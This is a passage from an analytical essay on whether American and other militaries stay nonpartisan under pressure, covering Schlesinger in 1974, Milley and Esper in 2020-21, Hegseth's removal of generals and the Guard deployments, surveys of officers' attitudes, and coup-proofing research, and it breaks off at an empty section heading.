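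The demand for a new oath is at least easy to recognise. Officers who cannot judge whether an emergency decree is lawful can still notice that their oath now names a man instead of the constitution. They could learn in advance to refuse such a change, but they would have to refuse together, and decide to do so before any of them was asked to swear.

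## Has American military nonpartisanship held when it was tested?

American officers have faced less obvious tests than German soldiers did in 1934, when they had to swear loyalty to Hitler by name. No American president has required such an oath. In 1974, in 2020 and 2021, and again since 2025, American officers served presidents who held office lawfully and whose orders were mostly legal, or at least arguably so. For the first two periods, much of the evidence comes from participants' later accounts, given when they had reputations to protect.

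### Schlesinger's instruction, 1974

By the end of July 1974 the Supreme Court had ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes, and a House committee had approved articles of impeachment. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, worried about Nixon's state of mind. He reportedly told General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), that commanders should check any unusual order from the White House with him before acting on it.

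Newspapers reported the story about two weeks after Nixon resigned on 9 August. Seymour Hersh published a fuller version in The Atlantic in 1983. In his account, Schlesinger also worked out how quickly the 82nd Airborne Division could reach Washington if the Marines there sided with Nixon. In later retellings, the instruction also covers nuclear launches. No written order has come to light.

Whether Schlesinger overstepped depends on which version is right. In ordinary operations the chain of command runs from the president through the defence secretary, so he could say that he was only stopping the White House from bypassing him. But a president can order a nuclear strike without the secretary's consent. If Schlesinger told commanders to wait for his approval of a launch, he took a power that no law gave him.

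Nixon seems never to have sent an unusual order. He resigned after Republican leaders in Congress told him he had too little support to survive a Senate trial. Law and party politics therefore removed him, and nobody learned whether commanders would have checked with Schlesinger or simply obeyed. Schlesinger, a civilian, had decided on the precaution himself, apparently because he was not sure that officers would refuse an improper order on their own.

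### Lafayette Square, June 2020

On 1 June 2020, a week after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, police cleared protesters from Lafayette Square, beside the White House. President Donald Trump then walked across the square to pose for photographs outside a church. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went with him, Milley in combat uniform. Trump had threatened that day to send the military into states whose governors did not stop the unrest, and about 1,600 active-duty soldiers were moving to bases near the capital.

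Both men soon publicly distanced themselves from the president. On 3 June Esper told reporters, "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act", the law that lets a president use troops against domestic unrest. On 11 June Milley apologised in a recorded speech to National Defense University graduates. He said he should not have been there, because his presence made the military seem involved in domestic politics.

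Other parts of the account rely on participants' memories. Esper wrote in his 2022 memoir, *A Sacred Oath*, that Trump had asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. Trump denied asking this. Milley drafted a resignation letter but never sent it. According to the journalists Susan Glasser and Peter Baker, he told his staff that he would fight from the inside.

Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act. Esper probably made it politically harder for him to do so, since Trump would have had to publicly overrule his own defence secretary. But Esper was a political appointee, and advising against the use of a lawful power was part of his job. A determined president could have dismissed him that afternoon and signed the order. Milley's decision to stay in his post and resist Trump from within is harder to defend, because voters could not see or judge it.

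### After the 2020 election

Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, six days after the election he lost to Joe Biden. In December Michael Flynn, a retired general who had been Trump's first national security adviser, said on television that the president could use the military to rerun the vote in states Trump had lost. The Army's civilian secretary and its chief of staff responded on 18 December that the military had no role in deciding an American election. A draft executive order dated 16 December directed the defence secretary to seize voting machines, but Trump never signed it.

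On 3 January 2021 all ten living former defence secretaries, Republicans and Democrats, published a letter in The Washington Post. They wrote that the election was over and that using the armed forces to settle disputes about it would lead into "dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional territory". They added that officials who ordered or carried out such measures might face criminal penalties. Officers knew most of this already, but if Singh is right about how coups work, the letter was useful because each officer now knew that his colleagues had read it too. The mention of prosecution also gave anyone unmoved by the constitutional argument a reason to refuse.

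Three days later a crowd attacked the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Biden's victory. The National Guard arrived more than three hours after the Capitol Police first asked for help. Army leaders had worried about how soldiers at the Capitol would look, only seven months after Lafayette Square. The House committee that investigated the attack found no evidence that Pentagon leaders had delayed the Guard deliberately, but it accepted that some of them had feared Trump would give the troops an illegal order. If that fear slowed them, their concern to keep the military out of politics left Congress without the Guard's protection for longer.

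On 12 January 2021 the eight members of the Joint Chiefs told the whole force in a memorandum that disrupting the constitutional process was "against our traditions, values, and oath" as well as against the law, and that Biden would become commander-in-chief on 20 January. Congress had confirmed the result five days earlier, so the chiefs were following the body with authority to decide, which weakens the objection that generals should not announce who has won an election. Because Congress had already acted, the memorandum is also weak evidence of what the chiefs would have done if the crowd at the Capitol had prevented the count.

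Trump tried to overturn the result of the 2020 election through lawsuits, false slates of electors, and pressure on state officials and his vice-president. He never ordered soldiers to help, so no American officer received an order like the ones Yoon gave in Seoul. Perhaps Trump had learned in June that the Pentagon would resist, in which case the norm worked as a deterrent. But his lawyers may have talked him out of using soldiers, or he may never have seriously wanted to. The judges who rejected his lawsuits, the state officials who refused him and the members of Congress who returned on the night of January 6 to finish the count all had to act against his wishes, but the officers did not.

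### Milley's telephone calls and the nuclear meeting

Milley's private conduct in those months is the most disputed part of the record. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that he called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. In their account, he promised to warn Li if one was coming. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley on 8 January to ask what would prevent an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. He then gathered the officers of the Pentagon's command centre, went over the launch procedure and told them, "I'm part of that procedure." He asked each of them to confirm that they understood.

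Milley told the Senate under oath in September 2021 that he had made the first call at Esper's direction and had coordinated the second with the office of the acting secretary, Christopher Miller. He said his task was to convey that Trump did not intend to attack, and that he had held the nuclear meeting to remind everyone of the procedure. Miller, however, said he had not authorised the second call. Milley also confirmed that he had talked to Woodward, so the book's dramatic account may come partly from him.

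Milley's defenders think he calmed China, a nuclear-armed rival, and made sure that nobody would skip a step if Trump ordered a nuclear strike. His critics included people who disliked Trump. Alexander Vindman, a retired lieutenant colonel who had testified in Trump's first impeachment, said that if the reports were true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign.

If Milley described his instructions accurately, the calls were fairly ordinary military diplomacy. The nuclear meeting is more troubling. By law the chairman advises the president and is not in the chain of command, so a launch does not need his consent. An officer who left the meeting thinking his consent was required would have been wrong. Milley told the Senate that he understood this. But a future chairman who distrusted a president could cite the meeting as a precedent, whether or not the distrust was justified.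 Trump ordered no strike, so Milley's arrangement also went untested.

### Removing the generals

In February 2025, a month into his second term, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without explanation. Brown had signed the memorandum of January 2021 as head of the Air Force, though nothing shows that this was the reason. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, have also pushed out the heads of the Navy and Coast Guard, the general who ran the National Security Agency, the Air Force's vice chief and three top military lawyers, according to Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). They pushed out General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, in April 2026. By the end of September more than two dozen military leaders had gone, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Hegseth confirms that the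 U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals*.

The removals continued in October with the dismissal of Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, according to Stewart (2026) in *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*. Frankerl, in *Uniformed Conformity*, reports that the Army's civilian secretary, Dan Driscoll, had resigned in August 2026 after clashing repeatedly with Hegseth over fired generals and blocked promotions.

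Hegseth's defence is partly constitutional. He says the president is choosing the leaders he wants, and the law allows a president to replace a chairman of the Joint Chiefs at any time. Truman removed MacArthur, and Barack Obama removed his commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, in 2010. Officers who believe in civilian control have to accept that an elected president can end their careers.

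The Pentagon also argues that the military has too many senior officers. Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025) reports that when Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, he pointed out that the United States had 17 four- and five-star generals for some 12 million troops in the Second World War and now has 44 four-star officers for 2.1 million. The Pentagon's summary in Air University's *This Week in DOD* says the cuts accompanied a review of the whole command structure and quotes Hegseth denying that they were "meant to punish high-ranking officers". Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said there might be "some validity" to trimming a top-heavy military, but he wanted to see Hegseth's reasons first.

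Critics call the removals a purge. The political scientists Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, in *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, argue that Hegseth is reshaping the force to match his ideology and encouraging soldiers to side with one part of society against the rest. Frankerl contrasts him with George Marshall, who also removed many officers before the Second World War, but to find better wartime commanders rather than more pliant ones. The Associated Press found that Hegseth had given no specific reasons for the best-known firings, though most were tied to a belief that the officers had supported diversity programmes. A disproportionate number of those removed were women, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth is set to announce more cuts* (2026).

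Hegseth's own figures make the argument about a top-heavy officer corps harder to accept. On 30 September 2026 he told troops that the Pentagon had fired 10 per cent of generals and admirals and cut the number of posts by another 10 per cent, for a "20 percent reduction across the board". Yet by the Pentagon's counts, the number of active-duty generals and admirals rose from 831 at the end of May 2025 to 851 at the end of July 2026. Officials had described the 20 per cent cut as an order for the services to carry out by 1 January 2027, which would remove about 170 officers and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026). The Pentagon would not say whether the cut was finished or still under way.

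Two months later, on 1 December, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reported that neither Hegseth's office nor the services would yet say anything about meeting the target. The reductions may still come, since the Pentagon can leave posts empty by not sending Congress names to fill them. Until July, however, the department had lost many generals without reducing their total number, as one would expect if the main aim was to replace people.

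The officers whom Trump and Hegseth removed could do little but leave, because the norm that forbids a general to overthrow a president also forbids him to cling to his post. Voters have been freer to object. Nancy Lacore, a vice admiral whom Hegseth fired in August 2025, won a House seat in South Carolina as a Democrat in November 2026, when her party took control of the House. The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* reports that she told The Washington Post she would vote to remove Hegseth. An attempt to impeach him failed on 10 November, before the new members took their seats. Lacore's candidacy was legal, but if fired officers regularly run as opposition candidates, it will become easier to portray their former colleagues as partisans.

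### Two addresses at Quantico

Hegseth gave his 2026 figures in his second speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. For the first, on 30 September 2025, he summoned hundreds of generals and admirals from around the world. He told them that if his words made their hearts sink, they should "do the honorable thing and resign". Trump then spoke of an "invasion from within" and proposed using American cities as training grounds for the armed forces.

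The officers stayed almost completely silent, according to the NPR report in WBOI's *Leaning into culture war flashpoints, Hegseth says he has transformed U.S. military*. Some observers took this as a small victory for nonpartisanship, and it was more restrained than the response at Fort Bragg that June, where soldiers booed Trump's opponents during a speech. But sitting quietly through a political speech is about the least the norm can require, and none of the officers had to decide in the hall whether to send troops anywhere.

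In 2026 Hegseth addressed junior officers and enlisted leaders. He told them that senior officers who had "responded positively" to his first speech were now leading formations, while those who had not "no longer work here". That is a political test by his own description, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance that the cuts punished nobody. In the same week he ended tenure for civilian professors at the military academies.

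### Soldiers in American cities

Trump had already begun sending troops into cities. In June 2025, after protests in Los Angeles against immigration arrests, he took control of California's National Guard over the governor's objection. The statute he used applies only if there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion, or the danger of either, or if the president cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces". A district judge ruled the order illegal within days, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals let the deployment continue.

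The Los Angeles deployment ended only after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump in a similar case from Illinois in December 2025. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the Los Angeles order had probably been illegal too (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). The judges gave the president only limited deference and adopted a narrow definition of rebellion. Somin, a law professor who had criticised the deployment from the start, thinks the decision will matter for future emergencies, although it came sixteen months after the order.

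Washington is different because the president commands the city's National Guard directly. Trump deployed it in August 2025, along with units from several states, to fight crime. Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that he had exceeded his authority, but an appeals court suspended her ruling and heard arguments on 14 October 2026. The government relies on an 1889 militia law, and the city argues that it allows deployment only in limited circumstances (Frudd, 2026, *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars*).

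The mission has meanwhile come to look more military. In memos dated 29 October, Hegseth approved tactical vehicles, 60 marked patrol cars and boats, and let soldiers carry rifles on some operations. Boston 25 News' *Hegseth allows National Guard to boost DC patrols with military vehicles* reports that nearly 3,100 Guard members were in the city in early November.

Federal judges disagreed about these orders for more than a year, so a commander could not easily have called them manifestly unlawful. Officers who obeyed were doing what their training required, and any restraint came from the courts. It also mattered who was defence secretary. In 2020 the defence secretary argued publicly against using active-duty troops on the streets, while in 2026 a later secretary signed the memos that extended the Guard's patrols.

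Patrolling a city is very different from seizing power, and the soldiers in Washington have received no order to interfere with Congress or an election. But the Pentagon has extended their mission to 20 January 2029, the last day of Trump's term, unless he ends it sooner. They are therefore due to be in the capital during the 2028 election and when Congress counts the electoral votes.

### The video on unlawful orders

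In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a 90-second video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. They named no particular order. The military was then killing suspected drug traffickers in strikes on boats, and some American allies questioned whether the strikes were legal. Several courts were also considering the National Guard deployments. Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!", according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay*.

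Hegseth could not discipline five of the six because they drew no military pension. The sixth, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, was a retired Navy captain. Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings to lower his retired rank and pay. Prosecutors also tried to charge the lawmakers under a law against encouraging insubordination in the armed forces, but a grand jury refused to indict them on 10 February, as Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video* reports.

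Two days later Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Kelly would probably win his free-speech claim, and barred the Pentagon from punishing him while the case went on. The government appealed. Its lawyer argued that retired officers can harm discipline just as serving officers can, and that Kelly's words were not "abstract legal education" when heard alongside his other criticism of military operations. Two of the three appeal judges seemed unconvinced at the hearing in May. One of them, Nina Pillard, observed that the Naval Academy teaches the same rule to every cadet (Cole, 2026, *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*). The injunction was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

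The government reasonably argues that when politicians of one party make a general appeal to refuse illegal orders, they invite soldiers to suspect any order from a president of the other party. But the video stated the law correctly, and the threat of execution was a far more serious breach of restraint than anything in it.

Serving officers have much less protection than Kelly, because Leon's ruling depended on Kelly being retired. A colonel who doubts an order normally takes it to a military lawyer rather than to the public. Hegseth dismissed the services' top lawyers in February 2025, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders.

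## Can the political loyalties of an officer corps be measured?

Hegseth claimed to know which of the silent generals at Quantico had responded well to his speech. Researchers have tried less intimidating ways to learn what officers think. They have mostly measured four different things, and people who quote the results often treat one as evidence of another.

An officer's party identification, partisan conduct, belief in civilian control and willingness to refuse an unlawful order are four separate things. Party identification is how close he feels to a party. Partisan conduct is what he does for that party, such as campaigning or posting insults about its opponents. Belief in civilian control is the view that civilians should decide policy.

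Belief in civilian control can make an officer less willing to refuse a civilian leader's orders. In 1979 Liberia's president, William Tolbert, personally ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd marching towards his mansion. Joyce (2021) recounts in *Mixed Messages* that they obeyed, that more than 40 protesters died, and that anger over the order contributed to a bloody coup the following year. A survey of those soldiers the week before might have accurately found strong support for civilian control.

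### Records that officers leave behind

Armies control access to their officers, and some officers follow Marshall in refusing even to vote. According to the INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, this is one reason surveys of their politics have been sporadic, so researchers also look for other evidence of officers' politics.

Many American states let voters register with a party, and researchers can match the voter files with lists of officers. But common names produce false matches, many officers stay registered in a state they left years ago, and some people register with whichever party's primary decides the local elections. Federal campaigns must disclose the employer of anyone who gives more than $200, but few officers give that much, and those who do are unusually interested in politics. Of these measures, social media posts are the closest to partisan conduct,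 but researchers can see only the accounts they can identify, and the officers who post most freely are probably those who care least about the norm of nonpartisanship.

In France, researchers have used votes in garrison towns to gauge the military's political leanings. Ifop's *Pour qui vote les casernes* (2019) found that the far-right Rassemblement National did well in small towns with large army units. According to The Irish Times' *French military nails its colours to Marine Le Pen’s mast*, the study concluded that the military's far-right vote peaked after the jihadist attacks of 2015, fell somewhat in 2017 and rose again in 2019. In one of the towns, Mourmelon-le-Grand, Marine Le Pen won 1,140 of the 1,829 valid votes in the 2017 presidential run-off, according to *Résultats de la présidentielle à Mourmelon-le-Grand*. That was 62 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent nationally.

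The town's result does not show how its soldiers voted. Suppose they cast 600 of those votes. If 55 per cent of the civilians chose Le Pen, 77 per cent of the soldiers did, but if 65 per cent of the civilians chose her, only 57 per cent of the soldiers did. Many soldiers may not have voted there. Brutel (2024) reports in *Presidential election 2022* that three quarters of French adults living in communal housing, which includes barracks as well as retirement homes, had not registered in the municipality where they lived. The garrison results are reasonable evidence that French soldiers lean further right than the country, but poor evidence of how much further.

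### How a list experiment works

Researchers can use a list experiment when they suspect that people will not answer a question honestly. They divide the respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Officers should obey the president even if he ignores a court ruling". Respondents in both groups report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

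Suppose the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the group shown a fifth statement agrees with 2.4. Because researchers assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should hold much the same views on the first four statements. Each person who agrees with the fifth adds one to his count, so the average rises by the share who agree, which here is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or about 30 per cent. If only 18 per cent agree when researchers ask them openly, about 12 per cent are hiding their view.

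This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 735 give a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true share could be from 20 to 40 per cent. Asking the same 1,470 people directly would give a margin of just over 2 points. The method also fails to protect someone who agrees with all five statements, since a count of five reveals that he agrees with the sensitive one, and the estimate is biased if the sensitive statement changes how people read the others.

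### American officers and cadets

*A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society* (Holsti 1998) used surveys from 1976 to 1996 and found that military leaders increasingly identified with conservative Republicanism. In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of North Carolina universities, ran a similar survey. According to Mystery Pollster's *Military* (2006), this survey copied the sample design of the earlier series, which drew partly on directories such as Who's Who. The project's directors wrote in The National Interest that they had surveyed about 4,900 Americans, including officers whom the services had picked for promotion or advancement. Both surveys therefore describe rising officers better than ordinary ones.

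The Triangle survey found that 64 per cent of the officers identified as Republicans. Its announcement, quoted in West Side Spirit's *Our Own Soviet Military; Green Insurgency* (2015), said that elite officers had "largely abandoned political neutrality and have become partisan Republicans". The figure does not support the claim about neutrality, because an officer can identify with a party and still serve neutrally.

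Jason Dempsey, an Army officer, surveyed nearly 1,200 soldiers of all ranks in 2004 for his book *Our Army*. He found that the Republican lean was strongest among senior officers, while many enlisted soldiers identified with neither party. The New Republic's *Private Opinions* reports that 11 per cent of Army personnel called themselves Democrats that year, compared with 33 per cent of civilians. It also reports that Republican identification among senior Army officers fell by 16 per cent over the next two years, so officers' party identification can shift quickly.

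Heidi Urben, another Army officer, surveyed more than 4,000 of her fellow officers in 2009 and asked about their conduct as well as their party affiliation. Brooks cites her work as evidence that a significant number of military personnel do not think they should be apolitical or nonpartisan.

In *Twice the Citizen*, Brooks and Grewal (2022) reanalysed answers that 2,901 officers and cadets had given the Triangle Institute. Those who thought military culture superior to civilian culture tended to have less confidence in political leaders. They were also more likely to favour appealing to the public against civilian decisions, insisting that leaders follow military advice, or keeping some policy areas for the military. Brooks and Grewal found the same pattern among 275 veterans in 2014 and 770 West Point cadets in 2020. These are correlations, but they bear more directly on civilian control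 than party identification does.

The largest study of whether cadets absorb the norm surveyed 1,470 West Point cadets, about a third of the academy, in December 2019 and January 2020. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) reports that 57 per cent were Republicans and 24 per cent Democrats, and that only 13 per cent thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media. But 28 per cent said they would not "resist civilian orders that threaten the country's democratic traditions". Eugene Fidell, a military lawyer, called that question vague. A cadet could take "resist" to mean anything from asking for the order in writing to mutiny.

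*What Makes a Military Professional* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022) sorted the cadets by how consistently they held the norms. About a quarter had "motivated" norms, which they upheld when convenient and dropped when the norms clashed with their party. *Following Orders or Following the Oath* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) added a list experiment and found that, when cadets could hide their answers, many supported following civilian orders even if these were at odds with democratic traditions. That suggests some had learned which answer West Point wanted without accepting it. However, nobody had surveyed the same cadets on arrival, so the study cannot separate what the academy taught them from what they already believed. Jim Golby, a former West Point instructor, thinks those who put orders first probably arrived with that view.

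Officers later in their careers seem more willing to resist, at least when they answer anonymously. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* reports a survey of 221 officers (18.4 per cent of those invited) at three war colleges between August 2020 and May 2021. Just over 87 per cent thought that the most senior officers could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and still be loyal to a higher good. About 55 per cent said they would probably resign if a civilian superior used the military to support one faction during civil unrest, and 35 per cent supported "slow-rolling" (deliberately delaying) an immoral order. These answers are encouraging if the danger is a self-coup, but because the survey asked about lawful orders, they are also evidence of weak belief in civilian control.

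### Recognising an unlawful order and refusing it

*4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025) reports a University of Massachusetts survey of 818 active-duty troops, conducted between 13 and 30 June 2025, soon after Trump had sent soldiers to Los Angeles. Nine per cent said they would obey any order, another 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent made no comment. The headline's "4 in 5" appears to count everyone else. When the researchers asked about particular crimes, such as shooting civilians or torturing prisoners, only between a third and a half said they would refuse.

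The order of the questions also made a large difference. When the researchers asked straight away, 69 per cent of troops said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56 per cent when they first asked about unlawful orders. In the same month, the same university laboratory put a similar question to 750 veterans and serving personnel, with a third option besides complying and refusing. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 per cent said they would comply. The samples differ, but a gap that wide is a reason to be cautious about quoting a single percentage of troops who would obey.

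The most relevant newer study is Oberfield's experiment in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (2026). American service members were divided over a president who undermined democracy. They became more willing to disobey unlawful orders after reading that a bipartisan Congress had spoken up for democracy, but the same message from military leaders had no effect. The National Assembly's unanimous vote in Seoul was a similar bipartisan signal. Soldiers in a polarised country might never get such a signal, because a president attempting a self-coup would probably have the support of much of his own party.

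### Extremist attitudes in the Bundeswehr

Germany's armed forces have studied the more basic question of whether soldiers reject democracy itself. The defence ministry commissioned the research after investigators found a weapons cache on the property of a soldier in the KSK, an elite commando unit. For *Armed Forces in a Democracy*, Steinbrecher, Biehl and Leonhard (2023) surveyed 4,313 soldiers and civilian staff in late 2022. They found consistent right-wing extremist attitudes in 0.4 per cent of soldiers, a figure that rests on fewer than twenty people, and in 5.4 per cent of the public. They counted people as extremist only if they tended to agree with at least nine of 18 statements, on subjects such as dictatorship and antisemitism, and partly agreed with the rest.

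Only 20.5 per cent of the soldiers replied, and those with something to hide may have been less willing to. If 2 per cent of the soldiers who did not reply were extremists, the true share would be about 1.7 per cent, four times the published figure but still well below the share among the public. Some soldiers told the researchers that their comrades would not fill in the questionnaire truthfully, Leonhard says in *Nachgefragt bei Nina Leonhard* (2025). In DW's *Researchers* (2025), Anke Hoffstadt, who studies the far right, calls the survey academically sound but points out that the institute behind it belongs to the Bundeswehr.

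A low average is also only partly reassuring. Steinbrecher told DW that 0.4 per cent would still mean a high three-digit number of soldiers, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot detect networks. Reports of conduct help a little. More than a quarter of the soldiers had noticed at least one incident linked to political extremism in the previous year. A report to the Bundestag lists 177 recorded incidents across the force in 2023 and 252 in 2024, but says soldiers may simply have become more willing to report them.

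### Do the answers predict what officers do?

Charli Carpenter, who directs the Massachusetts laboratory, writes in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that whether troops would disobey unlawful orders is "a murkier question" than whether they recognise the duty to do so. There is very little evidence on whether they would. Many war-college officers said they would resign over immoral orders, but the researcher who surveyed them concedes that no prominent officer had resigned in protest during Trump's first term. Attitudes did not predict conduct in Berlin in 1920, when officials who shared many of Kapp's aims refused to work for him.

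An officer answers a survey alone but watches other officers in a crisis, which is partly why Grewal asked Algerian soldiers about the military as a whole. Opinions can also change with events. During the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, the share of veterans and serving personnel who wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by 10 points within two weeks. PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* describes a Norwegian experiment in a military setting in which people became less authoritarian after reading that support for strong leaders was unpopular.

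A proper test would require researchers to survey officers, wait for an attempted seizure of power, and then compare each officer's answers with their conduct. Such attempts are rare in the countries that allow surveys. The West Point cadets of 2019 will not command brigades until the 2040s. The outcome of an attempt may also depend on a handful of commanders, as it did in Seoul, and a sample of a thousand officers could miss all of them.

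The main obstacle is that researchers promise anonymity, and without names they cannot match officers' answers to their conduct. If they kept the names, they would hold a list of the officers most likely to refuse an illegal order, which would be useful to a ruler planning to give one. American war colleges have already worried about much smaller risks. They let their students take part in the 2020 survey only if nobody analysed the answers by party, and one dean cited "fears of politically motivated reprisals against our institution".

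## What happens when rulers choose officers for loyalty?

A ruler controls his officers' promotions and can judge their loyalty by their family, religion, friends or remarks they reportedly made in private. Many rulers use this power to protect themselves against coups, a practice called coup-proofing. Their choices also determine who will be in command if they later give an unlawful order.

### How rulers protect themselves

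The simplest method is to give the important commands to relatives, party members or men who owe their position to the ruler. Some rulers also rotate their commanders. Ülgül and Demir explain that frequent reshuffles stop a potential challenger from building a stable following. But a general who moves every year also barely knows the brigade he would have to lead in a war.

Rulers can also set up presidential guards, militias or militarised police outside the army's chain of command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. They usually combine this with surveillance. Jin's *Coup-proofing* describes security agencies with overlapping duties that each report separately to the leader, so that plotters cannot safely recruit anyone. This surveillance hampers officers planning to refuse orders together just as much.

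Jin also counts cuts in military spending and civilian appointments to posts such as the interior ministry. In Gabon in 2019, forces that normally answered to that ministry helped defeat a lieutenant's coup. Other scholars include money and privileges for the army, but Jin leaves these out because a richer and more influential army is better able to seize power if it turns against the ruler.

### Do rival forces prevent coups?

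De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that rival security forces make coups more likely to fail but do not deter attempts, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. For a later book, she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021).

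She also traced sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see how rival forces affected the outcome. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the plotters' trouble coordinating across several forces mattered less than the rival force's own interests. Its members had a reason to fight because they expected a new junta to demote or disband them. A presidential guard can therefore defeat a coup even if none of its members care about the constitution.

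The finding that new forces provoke coups is less secure. Rumours of a plot may lead a ruler to create a guard, and De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out. The risk also seems to depend on the kind of force. New militias and intelligence services preceded more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Yet one of her examples of failure is Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah, who built up a presidential guard and lost power to a coup in 1966.

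Other researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing reduces coup attempts. Jin cites a study that found paramilitary forces made attempts less frequent and less successful, although the number of ground combat organisations made no difference. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he would have liked to see whether her results on coup success hold with other measures. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, suggests one way guards may help. Using data on coups from 1950 to 2017, he finds that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to win, and that a presidential guard makes capture less likely.

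De Bruin's research covers ordinary coups, not self-coups. But a president who has a force that answers only to him can use it to close parliament if the army refuses. Such a force also raises the risk that a coup attempt will escalate into civil war.

### Why an able general is dangerous

"Dictators and Their Viziers", by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents a formal model of the choice between loyalty and competence. According to the political scientist Gehlbach, it was the first model of that trade-off in autocracies. A dictator hires a vizier, or chief adviser, whom an enemy may try to win over. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy's plot will work, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A mediocre one cannot tell a promising plot from a hopeless one, so betrayal is too risky for him. Dictators who feel weak therefore choose mediocre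 viziers, even though they get worse advice. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, "Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent", Sonin calls the model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a competent general has a 10 per cent chance of betraying the ruler and would have a 10 per cent chance of losing a war. A loyal but weaker general has a 1 per cent chance of betraying him and would have a 40 per cent chance of losing. War comes with probability *w*, and either a betrayal or a lost war ends the ruler's career. He survives with probability 0.9(1 − 0.1*w*) if he appoints the competent general and 0.99(1 − 0.4*w*) if he appoints the loyal one.

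| Chance of war | Survival with the competent general | Survival with the loyal general |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| 29% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 59.4% |

The ruler prefers the loyal general as long as the chance of war is below about 29 per cent, but his country might not. At a 10 per cent chance of war, appointing the loyal general raises the risk of a lost war from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the soldiers and civilians who would suffer gain nothing from the ruler's extra security.

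Some rulers survive defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991. If a lost war removes the ruler only half the time, he prefers the loyal general until the chance of war reaches about 59 per cent. In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin explain why this preference may grow stronger over time. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to fear if he falls. He then values loyalty even more, and is left with subordinates who cannot stop him from making disastrous decisions.

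A professional norm of civilian control makes a competent general safer for a ruler who governs lawfully but riskier for one who plans to break the law. If believing in the norm cuts the general's probability of betrayal from 10 to 2 per cent, and the ruler knows it, the ruler prefers him to the loyalist whenever the chance of war is above about 3 per cent. But a ruler who plans to annul an election will count a refusal to help as betrayal. If he puts the chance of refusal above 34 per cent, he prefers the loyalist even if war is certain.

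### What it costs in battle

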